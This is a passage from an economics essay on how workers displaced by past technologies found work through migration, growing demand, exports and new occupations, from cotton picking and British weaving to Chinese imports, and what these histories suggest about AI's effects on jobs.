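*The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) had reached nearly the opposite result, with 79 percent pull and 21 percent push. Donald Holley later put pull at 60 percent. The estimates disagree partly because they are shares of different totals. Peterson and Kislev compared only two causes, so their 79 percent is a share of what those two explain together. In the second row of the table, machines and outside wages together explain 36 percent of the decline. Wages account for 26 of those 36 points, which is nearly three quarters of the explained part but only about a quarter of the whole decline.

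They also studied different years. Peterson and Kislev started in 1930, eighteen years before commercial production of the machine began, so they had to estimate what machine harvesting would have cost from the charges for harvesting wheat. Their period includes the war, when factories and the army drew people out of the fields. Holley studied 1949 to 1964, as Grove and Heinicke did, and his answer lies between the other two. The economic historian Gavin Wright described pull in the 1940s followed by push in the 1950s, which is consistent with most of these results.

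The federal government helped push pickers out of the cotton fields. From 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964, its Soil Bank programme paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton. In 1958 the programme took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, 29 percent of the land under cotton two years earlier. Grove and Heinicke estimate that hand-picking fell at least one and a half times as fast in the Soil Bank years as on average. The government also paid for much of the research that adapted the cotton plant and the cotton gin to mechanical picking. Proposals to retrain the pickers or help them move never became law.

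Departures could also cause mechanisation. When the Mississippi broke its levees in 1927 and flooded 26,000 square miles, many Black families left the flooded counties for good. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared these counties with similar ones nearby and found that landowners in the flooded counties later farmed with more machinery and other capital. Migration requires employers and officials to let people leave, as well as a better place to go, and these landowners would have preferred to keep their workers. Planters could apply to the Red Cross to have workers sent back from the relief camps, and the National Guard whipped 21 Black men for trying to escape from one camp.

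Little is known about what happened to individual pickers, because Grove and Heinicke measured cotton and did not follow people. Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of 1950s migration to the picking machine alone. Many displaced pickers may have stayed where they were, moved to small towns or left years later. The people who moved north tended to have more schooling and better prospects, but they often arrived in segregated neighbourhoods with poor schools and few jobs. Some of the deepest rural poverty in the United States is still in the old cotton belt. Mechanisation probably helped Black Southerners in the long run, because planters who no longer needed cheap field hands had less reason to block civil rights laws, but it did little for pickers who were already middle-aged in the 1950s.

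### Fifty million emigrants

Nineteenth-century Europeans could leave for another continent. Hatton and Ward (2018), in *International Migration in the Atlantic Economy 1850-1940*, estimate that about 50 million people went to the New World in those years, three fifths of them to the United States. Williamson (1998), in *The Economics of Mass Migration*, gives almost 60 million for roughly the half century before 1914. In an average year, 12 of every 1,000 people left Ireland, while fewer than one in 1,000 left France. Immigrants landing at Ellis Island between 1900 and 1910 were 26 on average, mostly male and mostly single, so emigration too absorbed the young more easily than the middle-aged.

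Wages in the New World were almost three times as high as in Europe in 1870, according to Macmillan's *Wages in Europe and the New World*, but the poorest workers in the poorest countries mostly stayed at home because they could not afford the ticket. Emigration from a country typically rose as it began to industrialise and people could save for the passage. It rose further as earlier emigrants sent back money or prepaid tickets, and fell again once wages at home had caught up. Small differences in cost also affected how many people left. When shipping cartels were holding fares up between 1899 and 1913, 22 percent fewer passengers travelled to the United States and Canada.

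Emigration also reduced competition for jobs among the people who stayed. Williamson estimates that by 1910 it had cut the labour force in the countries around Europe's edge by 22 percent and enlarged the New World's by 49 percent. Drawing on papers written with Alan Taylor and others, he concludes that migration can explain about 70 percent of the narrowing of real wages between countries in the late nineteenth century. By 1910 New World wages were only about twice as high as Europe's.

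The 70 percent figure is probably too precise. Taylor and Williamson (1994), in *Convergence in the Age of Mass Migration*, warned that their method considers only the labour market and leaves out changes that could offset the effect. If investors followed the emigrants across the Atlantic, for example, emigration would have raised wages in Europe by less. Ireland's population fell to little more than half its former level, largely through emigration, and O'Rourke, Boyer and Hatton, in *The impact of emigration on real wages in Ireland 1850-1914*, calculate that Irish wages would have grown more slowly if people had stayed. But a later study, *Convergence in the pre-1914 Atlantic economy*, estimates an average wage for all Irish wage earners and finds that wages caught up with Britain's quickly in a few occupations but more slowly overall than earlier work suggested.

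Emigration was also often temporary. Many emigrants went to the United States for a few years of good pay and then returned home. Older estimates have about 40 people leaving the country for every 100 who arrived. Newer estimates, based on Ellis Island records, put the figure at 60 in the 1900s and 75 to 80 in the 1910s.

The destination countries then restricted immigration. The United States had already barred most Chinese workers in 1882. It added a literacy test for all immigrants in 1917 and quotas in 1921, and arrivals from the countries under quota fell by two thirds within a year. Canada, Australia, South Africa, Brazil and others tightened their rules over the next decade, and between 1930 and 1932 Australia, New Zealand and Canada even restricted immigrants from Britain.

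Timmer and Williamson compared immigration policies in five New World countries from 1870 to 1930 and found that governments restricted immigration when unskilled workers were falling behind. The number of arrivals had no consistent effect on policy. Recessions also made restriction more likely, especially after years of growing hostility to immigrants. American unemployment rose from 5.2 percent in 1920 to 11.7 percent in 1921, the year of the first quota. Emigrating is therefore likely to be harder in a slump that hits several countries at once.

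### The Great Depression: back to the land

The US farm population fell during the 1920s, from 32 million in 1920 to 30.5 million in 1927, while tractors spread and growing cities took in many of those who left. By 1930 farms had nearly a million tractors. After the 1929 crash the movement reversed. Few parts of the country wanted more workers between 1930 and 1933, and the farm population rose by 2 million in three years, although farm prices had collapsed.

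Boone and Wilse-Samson, in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, find that people moved away from mechanised farming during the Depression. They followed about 9 million men from the 1930 census to the 1940 census, which also recorded where people had lived in 1935, and compared counties in the same state. Tractors work badly on slopes, so they used smooth land to identify where farming could mechanise easily, regardless of other local conditions. Smooth counties lost people and farm jobs relative to hilly ones. Workers who left mechanised farms often moved to poor, unmechanised farms, where they could grow food and live with relatives. People from towns also moved to these farms, especially where local industry had suffered most.

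Their tracing covers only 15 percent of men and no women. They also matched some men to the wrong person, which makes moves look more common than they were. Their results held up with other matching methods, and a separate farm census gave similar results for moves from town to farm.

The pattern appears only during the slump. Before 1930, a farmhand displaced by a tractor could usually find a job in the city. Once the city had no jobs, he moved to less productive work than he had lost. This kept people fed when public relief was scarce, and in 1931 Franklin Roosevelt, then governor of New York, spoke on the radio in favour of moving large numbers of people out of the cities. It depended on many families having a relative with land. A quarter of the men in the study lived on farms in 1930, compared with only one or two percent of Americans now. A displaced office worker today is more likely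 to move into a parent's spare room, which provides shelter but no work.

### Factory towns after 2000

Imports from China grew quickly after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and they hit some American towns much harder than others because towns made different things. Economists expected people to move from the towns that lost factories to other parts of the country. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used employer records to follow workers from 2000 to 2019, comparing commuting zones (clusters of counties where people both live and work) with more and less exposure to Chinese imports.

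They report their results for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, which is a large but not extreme difference. For every 1,000 working-age residents in 2000, such a zone had by 2019 about 14 fewer factory jobs and 35 more jobs outside manufacturing than it would have had with average exposure. The number of jobs had therefore recovered, but only about two of those 35 extra jobs came from a net movement of workers out of local factories. Most of the rest went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to adults who had not been working then, many of them immigrants in their first American job. The zone also had more working-age residents, so the share of them with a job was still about one percentage point lower than elsewhere.

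Factory workers in these zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere. Among those who had a factory job in 2000 and were still of working age in 2019, the share working in another zone was 1.6 percentage points lower for workers from the more exposed zone, and the share working outside manufacturing near home was 2.5 points higher. The new jobs paid less, with about 62 percent of the zone's net job gain in the lowest third of earnings and only 6 percent in the highest third. These places had fewer jobs than comparable ones for about a decade before employment recovered.

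Why did so few leave? Autor and colleagues list three possible reasons without choosing between them:

- Moving costs money and separates people from family and friends.
- Housing gets cheaper in a declining town, and benefits go further there.
- The towns to which a laid-off furniture worker might have moved were often losing factories to the same imports.

They find some support for the third. The shock reduced the number of people moving into exposed zones, and workers in one exposed zone would have had the same reason to avoid another. This evidence is indirect, because the records do not show where the missing newcomers would have come from. Other studies, of coal booms and busts and of mass layoffs, have found that less-educated Americans do move.

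Autor and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, an explanation of who paid for the 35 new jobs. Former factory workers stayed and grew old, and Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, brought in money from the rest of the country. Hospitals and clinics hired graduates and immigrants, whose children needed teachers. If so, these towns recovered partly because taxpayers elsewhere were still earning.

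### When the same software arrives everywhere

Migration can absorb displaced workers only if demand for their labour is higher elsewhere than at home, the government there lets them in, and they can afford the journey and housing. Cotton pickers in the 1940s met these conditions, at least if they were young and planters did not stop them from leaving. In the early 1930s, the first condition was not met anywhere in the country.

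If AI replaced only cognitive work, it would threaten the first requirement again, for a different reason. An accountant in Cleveland who loses her job to software gains nothing by moving to Denver if firms there buy the same software in the same month. Office software faces few of the obstacles that slowed the mechanical cotton picker. That machine took more than a decade to spread across the country because soils, farm sizes and wages differed, and because farms still needed people to weed by hand until the late 1950s.

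Places that adopt AI slowly would be only a partial refuge for displaced workers. Southeastern growers harvested almost all their cotton by hand throughout the 1950s, so a picker from Arizona could in principle have gone to Georgia. But the cost of hand-picking a pound there, most of it pay, fell by about a fifth between 1949 and 1960, partly because machine-picked cotton from the West was lowering the price for all growers. A country that kept AI out of its accounting firms would have the same problem, because its companies could buy their accounts from abroad. It could protect its accountants by law, for example by requiring a licensed human to sign the accounts, and some countries will probably do so. But an American accountant would need a visa, the language and a local licence to work there.

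Regional differences are more likely to last in work that has to be done on the spot, such as repairing a roof or bathing an elderly patient, because it can't be imported. If AI left physical work to people, demand for builders would still be higher where houses, power lines and data centres are going up, and demand for carers would be higher where many residents are old. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay for this work rises while office pay falls, so some people would have a reason to move. They would be changing both their kind of work and their town, which the factory workers of the 2000s rarely did.

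Americans also move less than they used to. About one in five changed address each year in the 1950s, and by the early 2020s fewer than one in ten did, according to the Census Bureau. The economists Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag blame housing costs for much of the decline in moves to rich areas. Lawyers still gain by moving to New York, but for janitors the higher rent cancels out the higher pay. AI that replaced only cognitive work might ease this problem if expensive cities lost many of their office jobs and rents fell. But cheaper housing would also give the people who had lost those jobs a reason to stay, as it may have done in the factory towns.

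Immigration rules have also tightened. In September 2025 the US government put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for foreign graduates. This affects American towns as well as foreigners who want to work in America, because immigrants took many of the new jobs in places hit by imports. The record of 1917 to 1932 suggests that if AI drove down office workers' pay in many rich countries at once, their governments would be more likely to restrict immigration further than to loosen the rules.

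If AI substituted fully for human labour, displaced workers would have few places to go for work, except where robots arrived late or customers insisted on people. They might still have a strong reason to move if some countries taxed the owners of AI and shared the money among residents while others did not. The resulting difference in living standards could exceed the gap between Irish and American wages in 1870. American employers then wanted the work of Irish labourers, but residents would have little reason to admit newcomers who drew a share of the tax and brought them nothing.

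## Growing demand and export markets: the British cotton industry

Workers displaced by a machine don't have to move to another town or change trades if their industry grows fast enough to need them. British cotton is the usual example. Between about 1770 and 1850, the industry grew from a small one into the country's largest exporter as machines replaced hand spinning, which was probably the biggest occupation in Britain outside farming, and then hand weaving.

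### When cheaper goods mean more jobs

The town with the shoe machine bought twice as many shoes, but only ten of its twenty shoemakers kept their jobs. Keeping all twenty would have required four times the sales, because each pair took a quarter of the labour it had before. When a machine cuts the labour per unit and the price falls by the same percentage, jobs grow only if sales rise by a larger factor than labour per unit falls.

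Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, expresses this in algebra. If an industry has L workers who each make A units, it produces A × L. If competition holds the price to the cost of labour, a unit sells for p = w/A, where w is the wage. Customers buy D(p) units at that price, so the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. Since 1/A = p/w, this equals p × D(p)/w, or customers' total spending on the product divided by the wage. At a given wage, an industry whose product gets cheaper therefore hires more people only if customers spend more on the product in total, which they do when the price elasticity of demand is above one.

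Suppose 100 weavers earn $100 a day each and make 1,000 yards of cloth, which sells for $10 a yard. A better loom cuts the labour in each yard by 10 percent, and the price falls to $9. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, sales rise by 20 percent to 1,200 yards. Customers now spend $10,800 a day, enough to pay 108 weavers. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by only 5 percent to 1,050 yards, and customers spend $9,450, enough to pay the equivalent of 94.5 weavers.

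Faster technical progress makes the gain or loss in jobs larger. Bessen points out that where demand is elastic, an industry that automates faster also hires faster, contrary to the common view that speed destroys jobs. This holds only if each yard still requires some human labor and the mill passes its savings on to customers. If the owner kept the price at $10, customers would buy no more cloth than before and the mill would need 90 weavers.

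### Textiles, steel and cars

Bessen tested this on two centuries of American data. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the labor needed more than tripled. Steel and car makers also hired for decades while output per worker rose fast. Then all three industries cut jobs. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and employment in basic steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

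His explanation starts from an observation the French engineer Jules Dupuit made in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, the people who already build with it save money, and others start using it to pave roads or to replace brick. Similarly, a family buys one set of clothes per person when cloth is expensive, and as the price falls it buys a second set, then sheets, then curtains. A price cut brings in many new purchases while most of these uses are still too expensive, but hardly any once nearly everyone has curtains.

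Bessen's estimates of the elasticity of demand fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He calls them very rough, and they rest on an assumed shape for the demand curve. The model fits the data closely, but smooth series that rise over a century are easy to fit. Imports also took jobs from American steel after 1982 and from textiles after 1995, in addition to the losses explained by saturated demand. The pattern of employment growth followed by decline is much better established than the individual estimates.

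In this model, the elasticity depends on how low the price is relative to income, not on how many years have passed. Unmet demand for cotton cloth lasted more than a century because the price took that long to fall. If another product's price fell as far in ten years, its industry could hire workers and then lay them off within one working life.

### Who got the jobs in British cotton

British cotton output grew by 10.8 percent a year between 1780 and 1800 and by 5 percent a year over the next half-century, according to Broadberry and Gupta's *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*. At those rates, output grew about ninetyfold in seventy years. Molk's *The rise, maturity and geographic diffusion of the cotton industry, 1760-1900* (2010) puts the exported share of output at about 75 percent in 1805–06, about half until 1840, and 67 percent around 1870. Cotton goods rose from an eighth of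 British exports in the late 1790s to nearly half in the late 1820s, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto. By 1841, cotton firms in Lancashire alone employed 188,000 people.

Hand spinners got few of these jobs. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning employed 8 percent of the British population around 1770, or about 700,000 people, nearly all of them women. Most must have spun wool or flax, since cotton was still a small trade. They worked at home, around the harvest and other jobs. Output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830, so yarn sales would have had to rise as much to keep them all at work. Cotton came close to that by 1850, but it had started from very little. Exports of wool cloth and yarn were worth less in the early 1820s than in the late 1790s. By 1851 the spinning factories employed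 less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys.

No one collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider pieced together what happened from more than 200 written sources. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found plenty of work for women, with spinning in more than half of the places he reported on. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered the Poor Law Commission's survey for its 1834 report, a third reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. Schneider found that more than 40 percent of the places that appear in both sources had spinning around 1770. By the 1830s none did, and half had only little or irregular work for women.

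The population and other things also changed in those sixty years, and parishes answering questions about poor relief may have emphasized the lack of work. But several blamed the end of spinning without being asked about it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that women gave up paid work because they preferred to stay at home. Historians have long treated handloom weavers as tragic figures, and Humphries and Schneider argue in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that hand spinners should be seen the same way.

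Spinning machines created a lot of work for weavers because factories produced far more yarn than the existing weavers could use, and until about 1810 there was no good machine for weaving it. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates how hand-loom weaving grew and then collapsed.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
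| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

*British cotton weaving, from Allen. He took the weaver numbers from 1806 onwards from estimates that G. H. Wood published in 1910, and calculated the 1780 figure from the quantity of yarn, assuming that each weaver used 150 pounds a year.*

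According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, many displaced spinners moved into weaving. Some probably did, but Allen describes the boom as a new lease of life for cottage work "but this time for men", and the parish replies show that many women were still short of work. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned nearly twice what they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

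Handloom weavers' pay fell well before most of their jobs went. Knowable Magazine reports average earnings of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 in 1820. Power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820, so they can't explain the whole fall. The end of the Napoleonic Wars probably contributed, as did the ease of taking up the trade, which let the number of weavers grow more than sixfold in forty years. A booming occupation that is easy to enter will absorb many displaced workers, but it may not keep paying them well.

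Most handloom jobs disappeared between 1835 and 1845. Few hand weavers went into the factories, according to the Toronto notes, and factory owners hired women, who cost less, to mind the looms. The power looms of 1850 needed about 125,000 weavers at two looms each, or up to 250,000 people if every weaver had an assistant. Weaving may therefore have employed about as many people as in 1820, but mostly different people, as in bootmaking. By mid-century a building labourer earned three or four times as much as someone still weaving by hand.

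Allen argues that the weavers' high pay led to the development of the power loom. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful one in 1802. It averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. Factories made up for the slower speed with longer hours, cheaper workers and a machine that prepared the yarn. Even so, Allen calculates that the loom was barely profitable, and only because hand weavers were so expensive. If weavers had still earned what they did before the boom, a loom would have needed to make about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed that inventors did not reach until about 1820. In Ireland, where wages were lower, linen manufacturers kept their hand weavers until the famine of the 1840s made labour scarce.

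His suggestion that nobody might have invented the power loom without the boom seems too strong, because Edmund Cartwright had put about £30,000 into the idea by the early 1790s, when weavers still earned about as much as labourers. The more modest claim, that high pay made a mediocre machine worth buying, is convincing. It matters for any occupation that grows because machines have taken over adjacent work, since employers facing high wages in that occupation will pay for a machine to do its work too.

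### Indian spinners and weavers

Before the factories, India was the world's main exporter of cotton cloth. As early as 1600 an unskilled labourer there earned little more than a fifth of the English wage, so British producers could not compete by copying Indian methods. Britain banned imports of printed Indian cottons in 1701 and of most plain ones in 1721. Broadberry and Gupta think that traders got round these bans and that the bans made little difference. British cloth became competitive when machines raised output per worker by more than the gap in wages. With wages five times as high, a British worker had to make more than five times as much cloth as an Indian worker to undercut Indian prices, ignoring the costs of transport and raw cotton.

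India's cotton cloth exports to Britain fell sharply from the 1790s, and its exports to other countries fell more slowly. In West Africa, British and Indian cottons shared the market about equally until Lancashire pulled ahead after the Napoleonic Wars. Transport costs protected producers inside India for longer. British cloth's share of the Indian market rose from about 10 percent in 1850 to 60 percent in the early 1880s. India was under British rule and could not set its own tariffs.

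These figures do not show how many Indians lost their work. Britain also exported 20 to 30 percent of its yarn, which would have put foreign hand spinners out of business but given hand weavers cheaper material. Still, some of the customers who kept Lancashire's mill workers employed had previously bought from Indian workers. The rest of the export growth came from people buying more cloth because it was cheap, which did not displace foreign workers.

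Lancashire's export jobs depended on other countries not yet being able to compete in making cotton cloth. More than 45 percent of its record cloth exports in 1913 went to India, according to *Textiles Since 1800*, but by then India, China and Japan could make cheap cotton cloth competitively. After the First World War, British exports shrank, beginning with those to China and India.

### Software, the first trial with AI

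Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so software gives an early indication of whether customers buy more when cognitive work gets cheaper. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were privately using AI.

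Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases (versions ready for people to use). The gain shrinks from commits to releases because people still have to review, combine and test the code. Demirer and colleagues infer from how fast it shrinks that machine-written code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other at these later stages.

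If a developer puts out 30 percent more releases in the same hours, each release takes about 23 percent less labour. For the same number of developers to stay at work, customers would have to take about 30 percent more software. That did not happen in the app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But the total use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

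On this evidence, demand for phone apps looks close to saturated. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, and many apps were already free, so cheaper programming could not lower their price. But the agents had been out for barely a year, and a good app may take longer than that to attract users. Demirer and colleagues also could not observe the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where I would expect most of the unmet demand. A small hospital that has never been able to afford its own scheduling program is like a family that could not afford curtains in 1810. Bessen gives an encouraging example from law, where the number of paralegals grew as software that searches documents for evidence spread, though that was before AI could also read the documents and draft the memo.

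Like weavers in the 1790s, programmers who review code now work on material that machines have made abundant. Weavers had about sixty years between the first spinning factories and the time when power looms wove most of the cloth. AI that completed a programmer's lines came out in 2022, and agents that write whole sets of changes were in wide use by 2025. Those agents already raise output at the later stages by more than Demirer and colleagues' model would predict if the agents only wrote code.

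If AI replaced only cognitive work, the trades that depend on cognitive work could gain as weavers did. Cheaper building plans might lead to more houses and more jobs for builders. The effect is likely to be smaller than in cotton, because plans are a much smaller part of the price of a house than yarn was of the price of cloth. Yarn made up more than 60 percent of the price of a standard cloth in Allen's calculations for 1800 to 1817.

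### When every country has the same machine

Britain had a lead of decades in cotton machinery, and its laws restricted the export of the machines until 1843. AI spreads much faster. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on the work of 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions (self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries is shrinking.

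A country can still gain export jobs if its prices fall and the world buys more, but it can't take customers from foreign competitors who have cut their costs by just as much. World exports can't rise without an equal rise in world imports. The firms that own the leading AI models may well export on Lancashire's scale, but they would do it with data centres, which employ few people once they are running.

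Countries that sell office work to richer ones have the most to lose. India's software and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, and call centres and back offices in the Philippines employ well over a million. Both countries compete on low wages, as Indian weavers did in 1700, but unlike the weavers they can buy the new technology at once. Suppose a customer's call costs $5 to answer in Ohio and $1 in Manila. If software lets each person handle twice as many calls, the costs fall to $2.50 and 50 cents. Manila is still cheaper, but the saving per call has halved, and some companies may decide that sending calls there is no longer worth the trouble. If the software can answer the call by itself for 10 cents, it is cheaper than a worker in either place, and the jobs in both places disappear.

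Low-wage exporters could therefore do reasonably well while AI only assists their staff, then lose the work quickly once AI can replace them. Unlike Indian weavers for much of the nineteenth century, they would have no protected home market to fall back on, because their customers are abroad and phone calls have almost no transport cost.

People who lose such jobs in poorer countries often can't afford to be unemployed. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, model an economy that imports AI and in which about half of workers are informal, without contracts or social protection. Cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers and moves more labour into the informal sector when AI substitutes for them, but it creates formal jobs when AI complements them. The model is based on Latin America and assumes that people can move freely into informal work,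 which would be harder if a million call-centre workers started selling food or driving taxis at once. It also treats the population as a single household, so it can't show how much displaced workers would lose.

In Bessen's formula, the number of workers is what customers buy divided by what each worker makes. If AI substituted fully for workers, production would need none, and extra demand would create no jobs. A country with copper or cheap electricity could still earn income from exports, but if robots ran the mine, the money would go to its owners and whoever could tax them.

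## New industries and new kinds of work since 1940

American cotton mills stopped hiring once their customers had nearly all the cloth they wanted. Some of the people who would once have worked in a mill became programmers, mental-health counsellors and nail technicians, occupations that were rare or unknown when the mills were growing. Economists who doubt that AI will cause lasting unemployment often expect new kinds of work to keep appearing, as they have for two centuries. But new work absorbs displaced workers only if employers hire people to do it.

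### Tasks lost to machines and tasks gained

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or machines. A shirt, for example, needs design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, marketing and transport. Suppose a shirt company has ten tasks, numbered by how well people do them compared with machines, from worst to best. Machines do tasks 1 to 4 and people do the other six. Each task accounts for a tenth of what the company earns after paying for materials. If that comes to $1,000 a day, workers get $600, a labour share of 60 percent.

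Then a machine takes over task 5, so people do five tasks and get $500. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss the displacement effect. The productivity effect, as in the town with the shoe machine, works the other way, because lower costs may let the company sell more shirts. For that effect alone to bring workers' pay back to $600, the company's income has to rise by a fifth, to $1,200.

Pay can also recover if the company finds something new for people to do. Suppose it starts doing market research, which becomes task 11, and drops task 1, which a machine did. (The model keeps the number of tasks constant, so a new task always replaces the oldest.) People again do six tasks out of ten and get $600, even if the company sells no more than before. This is reinstatement. For the whole economy, the three effects add up roughly as follows:

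*growth in total pay = growth in output − displacement + reinstatement*

Total pay is the number of workers times the average wage. If wages stay the same, employment grows as fast as total pay. If few people are looking for work, growth in total pay raises wages instead. The formula leaves out the effects of industries growing at different speeds and of changes in the cost of labour relative to machines, both of which have been small since 1947.

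The formula implies that mediocre machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", harm workers most. An automated telephone line that costs almost as much as the agents it replaces eliminates their jobs but saves too little money to pay for new ones. Cheap, excellent AI would therefore be better for workers than clumsy AI, as long as plenty of tasks still needed people. But if machines did all ten tasks, the company could double its income without paying anyone more.

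In the second half of the nineteenth century, American farming lost work to machines while industry gained new kinds of work. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in agriculture (the share of income paid to workers) fell from 33 percent around 1850 to 17 percent around 1870. The labour share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to new factory and office tasks. Industry was also growing faster than farming and paid a larger share of its income to workers, so total pay grew.

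### New tasks fell behind after 1987

Nobody counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from the labour share of each private industry in the United States. They took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain. They counted a negative remainder over five years as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

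| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in total pay | +2.5 | +1.33 |

*Percent a year, per head of population, from Acemoglu and Restrepo. The columns do not add up exactly because of the two smaller effects.*

In the four decades after the war, new tasks made up for almost all of what workers lost to automation. After 1987 they made up for half, and by 2017 total pay was about 10 percent lower than it would have been if new tasks had kept pace with automation. Slower output growth reduced pay by more than that. Annual output growth fell by nearly 0.9 percentage points, while the annual gap between losses from automation and gains from new tasks widened by about 0.35 points.

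Because the method assumes competitive markets, it attributes to automation any fall in an industry's labour share that had other causes, such as weaker unions or firms with more power to raise prices. It also understates both displacement and reinstatement in an industry that automated and created tasks within the same five years, since it measures only the difference. A later study by the same two economists, which the robotics site Robohub summarises, gives a similar history. In industries that adopted automation, displacement came to 17 percent of jobs between 1947 and 1987 and reinstatement to 19 percent. From 1987 to 2016 the figures were 16 and 10 percent. The second period is eleven years shorter, so displacement rose from about 0.43 to 0.55 percent a year, a smaller increase than in the first study. Reinstatement fell from about 0.48 to 0.34 percent a year, almost exactly as in the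 first study, so the slowdown in new tasks is the more dependable result.

### Looking for new jobs in the census

The US census asks people to describe their job in their own words, and clerks look up each answer in an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. When clerks keep finding a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared the editions of this index from 1930 to 2018 and listed the new titles, excluding rewordings of existing ones. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

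The index gained airplane designers and tattooers in 1950, mental-health counsellors in 1970, fingernail technicians and artificial intelligence specialists in 2000, and wind turbine technicians and sommeliers in 2010. Titles tend to enter the index well after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright both gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910, but "airplane designer" wasn't added until 1950. Restaurants also had wine waiters long before 2010. Much new work is an old activity that has become a specialism because it needs new skills or enough customers now pay for it.

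Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of Americans at work in 2018 had a job title added to the census index after 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. The census publishes the number of people in each broad occupation but not in each title, so the researchers assumed that workers were spread evenly across an occupation's titles. If ten of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 percent of its workers as holding new ones. This overstates new work if new titles start with few people in them.

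*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), by the same researchers, checks the earlier method against the job descriptions people wrote in the 1940 and 1950 censuses and in confidential government surveys from 2011 to 2023. In the recent surveys, 18.3 percent of workers held a title that had entered the index since 1970, whereas the earlier method would have put the share at about a third. If that method overstated the share since 1940 by the same proportion, the 60 percent estimate would also fall to about a third. The error is probably smaller for older titles, which have had time to spread, so the true share since 1940 is likely between a third and 60 percent.

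Even 18.3 percent of employment is a great many jobs, but they accumulated over about five decades. If AI eliminated half of today's cognitive jobs, 31 percent of American employment would disappear. At the pace of 1970 to 2018, new work would take more than eighty years to replace those jobs.

### Inventions that bring new titles

In their 2024 study, Autor and colleagues also looked for the origins of new job titles. They used software to compare the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's list of job titles, which indicates what the workers produce, and with an official list of their duties. A patent for strengthening fingernails resembles the title "fingernail technician", so they counted it as augmentation, an invention that makes a worker's output better or more varied. A patent for a wash-and-wear coat resembles the duties of laundry workers, so they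 counted it as automation.

Occupations with many augmentation patents, for inventions that help workers, gained new job titles and more jobs. Automation patents, for inventions that replace workers, brought no new titles and reduced employment. Demand also affected new titles, which appeared more slowly in occupations exposed to Chinese imports and faster where changes in the population's age brought more customers. The patents were classified by matching words, which is a crude way to tell the two kinds apart. But the findings held when the analysis included only patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the results arose because growing occupations attracted inventors.

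New work appears when someone invents a product or service that needs people, or when customers want more of one, so automation alone does not guarantee it. The secretarial jobs that appeared in new industries after telephone exchanges were automated may be an exception, which this test could miss because secretaries and telephone operators are different occupations. The distinction between augmentation and automation suggests that an AI tool that lets a nurse diagnose an illness is more likely to lead to new work than one that answers a company's calls without staff. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980, while the gains from augmentation have not grown.

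### Who gets the new work, and what it pays

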